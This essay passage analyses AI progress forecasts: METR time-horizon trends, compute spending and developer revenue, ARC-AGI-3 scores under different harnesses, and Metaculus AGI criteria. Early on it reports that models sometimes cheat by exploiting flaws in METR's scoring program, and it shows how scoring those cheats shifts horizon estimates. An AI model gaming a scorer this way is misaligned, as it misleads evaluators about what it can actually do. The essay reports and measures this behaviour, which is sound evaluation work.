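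The shortage of long tasks had been developing for some time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000, and one at a year-long task $300,000. Some attempts would fail, and METR would need several successes on each task for a decent average.

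Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. How METR scores cheating matters most when there are few long tasks. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with five honest successes, two cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 50% if the cheats count as failures, 63% if METR drops them, and 70% if they count as successes. With β equal to 1, the formula turns these rates into horizons of 16, 27 and 37 hours. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three different horizons depending on how it scored cheating.

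METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published this update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

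Others estimate horizons indirectly by fitting a relation between METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, estimated this way, for the best models on 1 September 2026. He argues that this figure far exceeds what OpenAI and Google record on their own research work. Nobody has observed a model completing 80% of tasks that long in a suite large enough to check the figure.

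METR has also tried a measure that does not need a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human workers achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

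METR roughly estimates that people would have needed 16 to 24 hours to achieve the two best results. That is surprisingly close to the newest time horizons, but it is based on a single contest and a very uncertain estimate of human effort. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300, so people were still cheaper above that budget.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Much of his case rests on differences between the benchmark tasks and real work, which METR's own paper lists. Every task must be one that a program can score, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments. The AI never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and few involve penalties for mistakes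 along the way.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Code can pass its tests even if no software team would want to maintain it. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, or even do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

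So Witkin is right that the horizon is a poor estimate of how much real work AI can do today. It could still be useful for forecasting if messiness divides every model's horizon by the same number. The trend on real work would then have the same slope but run some months behind. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, at different absolute levels, which is some evidence for this.

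Evidence also suggests that the slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is mostly in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these subjects, and computers can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, METR's software tasks are close to the best case for AI, and their doubling time would be too short to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

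The November update tested this kind of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Judgment seems to be improving, though two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

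Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It thinks its times are probably longer than experts would need, because these people lacked the background knowledge of someone already in the job. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

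In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation and found that the small sample threatens the horizon estimates more than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because METR averages only the successful ones. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the line on the chart shifts up or down and its slope stays the same.

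An error that grows with task length would still distort the measured growth rate. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If so, these people would have finished long tasks faster than a typical professional, and METR would have underestimated both the length of those tasks and the growth in time horizon.

Marcus praises the care put into the tasks and the technical report but calls the premise flawed. He objects to using human time to measure difficulty for a machine, and to the 50% success rate. In support of using human time, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that accompanied the original paper, reports that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the relation is uneven, though it is close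 to linear elsewhere.

The 50% bar matters to anyone who wants to use these systems, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would soon be fired. METR answers that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same of higher levels. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Under the logistic formula with β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of under ten minutes.

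The model can still be useful for longer tasks. If its answers are easy to check, a company can let it try several times and keep a success. But a 50% success rate is of little use when checking takes an expert as long as doing the task. METR's tasks all have automatic checks, so a low success rate does the least harm on tasks like these.

Newman objects less to the study than to the many readers who took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. He thinks it provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. METR was similarly cautious in its 2025 post, noting that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the trend's real-world impact was unclear.

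### From a horizon to a date

A date again needs a threshold, this time a horizon. With a doubling time in place of a yearly growth rate, the earlier formula for the wait becomes

wait = log₂(H*/h) × d

where H* is the chosen threshold, h today's horizon and d the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to software tasks that take a person a month. A work-month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A work-year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings away.

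| Threshold | 89-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |

The 4-month column is close to METR's doubling time since 2023, and the 7-month column is its doubling time since 2019. Counting from May 2026, the milestone falls between mid-2027 and mid-2030. Choosing a month or a year as the milestone affects the date about as much as choosing between the two doubling times. If slower growth in computing power lengthens the doubling time, every wait grows in proportion.

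The starting point is just as uncertain. At a 4-month doubling time, the gap between the two ends of Claude Opus 4.6's interval equals 15 months of progress, longer than the projected wait for a work-month horizon. Requiring 80% reliability adds eight months if β is 1, and a tenfold cut in horizons from the messiness of real work would add 13. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, which suggests a horizon well short of 16 hours.

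These adjustments mostly push the date back, but even together they add only a few years if the 4-month doubling continues, which is the best argument for taking the trend seriously. The trend has also run ahead of its original pace. With a 7-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, the best models would have reached about four hours by spring 2026, but METR's rough figure for Claude Mythos Preview was four times that. The evidence Newman saw against the most aggressive forecasts is weaker than it was in 2025.

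The chart gives no reason to think that any of these thresholds amounts to transformative AI. A system that completed half of all well-specified, month-long programming tasks would be enormously valuable, but it might still be unable to decide which projects were worth a month of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the longest horizon is a thousand times the shortest and all horizons double every four months, the kinds of work with the shortest horizons will reach a given length more than three years after those with the longest. If the doubling time is seven months, the delay is nearly six years.

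## Spending on compute: whether the input trend lasts and what it shows

Forecasts based on compute and those based on time horizons both assume that developers will keep getting much more computation each year. Whether they can depends largely on money, and people were already arguing about it in 2018. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

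Most of this growth came from bigger budgets. A 3.4-month doubling multiplies compute about 11.5-fold a year. If the price of computation halves every two years, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much each year, so the budget has to grow about eightfold a year. At that rate, a $10 million project becomes a $10 billion project in a little over three years. Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable.

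*On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, describes how two readers drew opposite conclusions from OpenAI's chart. The post treats capability as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Its author at first reasoned that compute was far higher than expected, so capability might be higher too and powerful AI closer. Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute started from the progress people could already see. If that progress had taken 300,000 times as much compute, the algorithms were worse than he had thought, and the growth in compute would soon stop. The post estimated that even companies the size of Google could sustain that growth for only about two and a half more years. The two readers disagreed mainly about how well anyone could judge AI's capability at the time.

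Growth slowed, as the warning about money predicted. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* finds that the largest runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend would have produced about ten. But GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so capability kept improving during this slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.1-fold a year, a doubling about every six months.

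Diminishing returns were another reason to expect a slowdown. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated that increasing a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate for AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar budget would raise it to only 90%. Record pass rates were already higher than those figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

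### What companies spend and earn

Recent figures for compute are mostly outside estimates. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. In November 2026, its *AI scaling* summarized later data showing that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Training compute can grow faster than total capacity only while developers give training runs a larger share of their chips, run them for longer, or take chips from other users. Developers still have some room to do this, because the leading ones do not yet use most AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

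Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are paying for much of the build-out. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their forecasts for 2026 capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

| Company | October forecast for 2026 | Rise in the midpoint since January |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $20 billion |
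| Microsoft | $170 billion | up to $30 billion (January figure estimated) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $15 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | up to $85 billion |

The four companies disclose what they have already spent in quarterly reports, which US rules do not require to be audited. Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. That is 84% of what the companies spent in all of 2024, so their yearly spending has nearly tripled in two years.

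The four companies now have little spare cash to fund further increases in capital spending. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report, compares $497 billion of capital spending over nine months with $498 billion of cash from operations. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. They can borrow to keep increasing their spending. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion on capital projects in 2027. If that estimate covers the same four companies, spending would grow by nearly 60%, which is still very fast but slower than in 2026.

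The revenue of AI developers is much smaller, and some of the figures are more reliable than others.

| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in its stock-market filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Interim accounts in its filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, run rate at end of October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Company-stated |
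| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI, run rate at end of November 2026 | about $50 billion a year | Press report |

A run rate scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, so it can be far higher than a company's actual sales in any year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures up to June, and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) gives the later ones. US rules require audited annual accounts in an IPO filing but allow unaudited interim figures.

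OpenAI's figures became public less directly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the 2025 figure to reporting by the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. The third-quarter figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the November run rate from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

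The two companies also count revenue differently. According to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of them. A change in definition can also alter the trend within one company. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recurring-revenue figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting, so any projection from the earlier figure started about 40% too high.

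### Longer projects, slower growth

Construction could slow the growth in compute even if the money is available. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and deploying it.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
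| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A project that size is already close to the bottom row of the table.

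Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each step before funding the next, because a single thousandfold jump would be a disastrous waste if the returns were poor. As lead times lengthen, investors wait longer between decisions, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

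The size of the effect is uncertain. One passage in the article implies an extra eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and Epoch AI considers four months plausible. Some developers also build much faster than usual. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a project of that scale typically takes one to two years. If developers spent a larger share of their compute on training, training runs could also keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after 2025, even if total compute grew more slowly.

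Events in 2026 support the argument about construction better than the one about cautious investors. Microsoft had expected to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Yet companies are committing to the next round of spending before they have seen the returns from the last. Google's parent company has more than $1 trillion in future purchase and lease obligations, and Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, about eleven times its yearly run rate.

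These commitments do not guarantee that the capacity will arrive. Anthropic warned in its filing that some suppliers rely on outside financing and might deliver late or not at all if they lost it.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

A slowdown in compute would also affect METR's trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by writing the time horizon as a function of effective compute:

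Y = F(A·C)

Y is the time horizon, C the training compute, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. When E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two grow at the same rate. With g for a growth rate, this means

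g_A = (λ/β)·g_E

Algorithms therefore improve in proportion to the growth in experimental compute, after an adjustment that takes only months at recent rates. The growth rate of the time horizon is

g_Y = ε·(g_C + g_A)

where ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, then both grow at its rate, g_R, and the equations combine to give

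g_Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g_R

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

Going from a one-hour horizon to a work-month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months, and the total becomes 103 months.

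A later slowdown causes a shorter delay. If it begins after three years, the horizon has already reached 35 hours, and it reaches a work-month after 67 months, a delay of 16 months instead of 52. Longer tasks and higher reliability require more growth, so more of that growth falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. On this path, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the past trend in task length continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

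The forecast depends on ε staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use much the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted the data fairly well across four orders of magnitude of compute, with ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. But the gains shrank somewhat at the highest levels of compute. When they allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

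METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, much shorter than seven months, which also challenges the assumption of constant growth. Unless growth in research compute sped up to match, the ratio between the two growth rates has changed. A temporary expansion of reinforcement learning could explain the change, and the old ratio might then return. If the change is permanent, a slowdown would start from a faster trend, and month-long tasks would arrive earlier than Whitfill and colleagues project.

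Their model also excludes, by assumption, a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more compute. Only compute enters the equation for algorithmic progress, so extra researchers, human or artificial, do not affect A. Whitfill and colleagues note that the model stops being accurate once such a singularity begins.

An appendix adds human researchers to the equation. Halving the growth rate of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction is small because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year. With the same estimates, labour could matter much more if AI supplied it. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year while AI agents expanded the effective research workforce tenfold a year, time horizons would grow about 12% faster than before the slowdown. This calculation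 assumes that more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If they cannot, most of the extra agents would be idle for lack of chips.

### What investment is evidence of

Revenue is good evidence that buyers want what AI systems can already do. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and more than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September. This demand is fairly concentrated, with five customers providing about a quarter of revenue. Revenue also does not always cover costs. In the third quarter, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on operations, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost about $0.6 billion.

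Capital spending and share prices reflect what executives and investors believe about the future. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Share Price*, 2026). But they could expect excellent returns without expecting AGI, since a data centre can be profitable if enough companies rent it to write software. Many also study the same charts as forecasters, including METR's, so their confidence is not independent confirmation of the trend.

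The spending is most informative about future compute. Companies have ordered chips and begun building data centres that should come into use over the next few years, which makes an abrupt stop less likely. But some companies expect their own spending to level off. Oracle, another cloud company, told investors that its capital spending would peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall.

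Spending on compute doesn't show that a capability exists, because investors can pay for a system before anyone knows how to build it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the company's core business plan. The share sale shows that people will fund this plan, but only the research can establish whether it works.

A fall in investment would be equally poor evidence that AI had reached its limits. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four largest data-centre operators lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, but their models were no less capable afterwards. A lasting loss of funding would still delay later systems by reducing the compute available to train them.

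### The burden of proof

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert argues that revenue growth has shifted the burden of proof. On plausible extrapolations, he thinks, AI would make up a large share of the economy within a decade, so anyone who expects a very long wait for transformative AI must explain why revenue growth will slow dramatically. He also thinks accusations of hype are more convincing when aimed at investors than at customers, who use AI every day and can judge its value.

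Schubert wrote this in May 2026, after Anthropic's revenue had tripled in a quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year. JoshYou calculated in reply that this pace would bring the company's run rate to $800 billion by the end of the year, but called it stupid to project that far and expected a slowdown within months. Anthropic's quarterly growth then fell from 144% to 47%, and its run rate reached $81 billion in October. OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew nearly 50%, but its run rate then stayed flat for two months, and EconoTimes reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan.

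Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, so this figure alone does not refute Schubert. But sharp slowdowns are normal for young companies. JoshYou quotes an analysis of fast-growing software firms whose growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles.

Applying this rule to AI gives a wide range of dates. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of about $130 billion in autumn 2026, ignoring differences in accounting. That would have to double about 6.5 times to reach a tenth of world output, or about $12 trillion. Starting from growth of 300% a year, their revenue would reach that level in about eight years if the growth rate fell by a third with each doubling, and in about 24 years if it fell by half.

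The prediction that AI will make up a large share of the economy within a decade therefore depends on the gentler slowdown. JoshYou gives a reason to expect that slowdown, noting that both companies kept more than doubling their revenue every year at a size where almost no company had done so before. Schubert is right that anyone who expects AI to remain a minor industry now has to explain why. But on this evidence, someone who expects AI to take two or three decades to become a tenth of the economy does not have the same burden.

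Revenue growth is also weaker evidence about transformative AI than about the size of the industry. Yarrow Bouchard replied to Schubert that narrow AI could make a lot of money without leading to AGI. Schubert himself cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked economists to assume AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Schubert suspects they had not thought the scenario through. But people with this view already expect AI to be very capable, so rising sales are weak evidence against their view.

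Bouchard's objection would weaken as revenue grew. The two companies' combined run rate is about a thousandth of world output, and a few successful uses such as programming could account for most of it. To earn $12 trillion a year, AI would probably have to do a large share of the world's paid work, and that revenue would be direct evidence of AI's effect on the economy.

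## ARC-AGI-3 and Metaculus: what would count as arrival

Revenue on that scale would show only after the fact that AI had transformed the economy. To recognise a milestone sooner, people need a test with a pass mark set before any system could reach it. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, is one attempt. Another is a pair of questions on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. Both questions define general AI by a list of tasks.

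### Games without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC test in 2019, along with a paper that defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games may not be very intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, released the third version of the test in March 2026.

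The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the games work. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

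The score rewards learning from few moves. For each level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI takes and h is the human baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. At five times as many it gets 4%, and ARC Prize ends the attempt there. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels carry more weight, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the last scores 67%.

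To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play games they had never seen. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. By saying that humans can solve 100% of the games, ARC Prize means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

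The earlier versions had stopped being useful tests of AI models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, then climbed as companies built models that reason at length before they answer. ARC Prize believes that training on solutions to similar puzzles, which a company can generate by the million, also helped. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

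For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less. None of the games contains words, numbers or cultural symbols, which removes much of the advantage of training on internet text. To keep the games varied, ARC Prize considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

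ARC Prize acknowledges that a company could still build lookalike games and train on them. Outsiders cannot directly check a commercial model's training data.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the launch figure below, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the GPT-5.5 figure, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the next two, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last.

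| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, at launch | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

In spring, the scores showed no trend from which anyone could have extrapolated this rise. The scoring probably makes progress look more sudden than it was, because a model that slowly gets better at understanding the games scores almost nothing until it starts to finish levels in a reasonable number of moves.

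Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected it to need many more moves. Astra, which scored 62.7%, therefore probably lost more points on games it never worked out than on games it finished slowly.

### Two scores on the same day

On 3 September, ARC Prize also gave Astra a score of 99.9% on the same set of games. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each frame of the game to the model, sends back its moves and determines how much it can remember.

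Astra reasons privately before each reply. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, that reasoning is lost by the next move, and the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features to preserve the private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

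For Astra the effect was larger still.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning, which might also explain why the Standard score was lower at low effort than with no reasoning. Without reasoning, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the notes, which survived, whereas at low effort it lost some of that thinking after every move.

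ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from before the launch, describes memory as one of the abilities the test was meant to probe, so software that supplies memory does part of the tested task for the model.

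ARC Prize also distrusted special software because its benefits may not carry over reliably beyond the games it was built around. A harness that Duke University researchers built around a small set of games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

OpenAI's results table lists Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentions Astra's different harness in a footnote. TNW, which had repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, later explained that the two scores came from different tests. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

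The 99.9% is still a real result. The adapter contains no strategies for ARC's games, and people who play them remember what they were thinking a minute ago. So the adapter is arguably the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people, and the Standard harness for comparing it with other models. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so even at 62.7%, Astra may have done better than a typical person. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20.

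OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

OpenAI's claim about the test and ARC Prize's caution are compatible. ARC Prize had defined beating the test as matching human efficiency on private games the AI had not seen before, and Astra did this with the adapter. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Grid games with fixed rules and a definite way to win cover only a small part of those skills.

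### The Metaculus criteria

The two Metaculus questions cover more kinds of skill. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks for a single system that can do four things, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarizes in plain language:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
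- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge of the world
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using only the screen and the normal controls, with less than 100 hours of play

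By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thought the Atari game was the only test AI had yet to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

This count is generous. The best-known Turing test of GPT-4.5, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, used five-minute conversations with ordinary participants, but Metaculus staff interpret the criterion as requiring well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this requirement makes the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria. GPT-3's developers reported that it scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and well below that on a more robust version. GPT-4 did well enough on the SAT, but a model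 trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams.

Newer models are far stronger and may well meet the first two criteria. But three models each meeting a different criterion would not satisfy the question, which requires a single system integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem.

The question about the "first general AI system" is harder. It also requires a single system, which must:

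- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who set out to unmask it
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic equipment
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and average 90%
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Leading models have averaged over 90% on MMLU, but that score meets only part of the third criterion. No AI system has completed the two-hour conversation or the model car in a widely accepted demonstration. The car is probably the biggest obstacle for companies that mainly build language models, because it requires dexterity as well as reasoning.

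### How the forecasts moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community median. The table gives the medians from several dated copies of its pages, including one that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026.

| Copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
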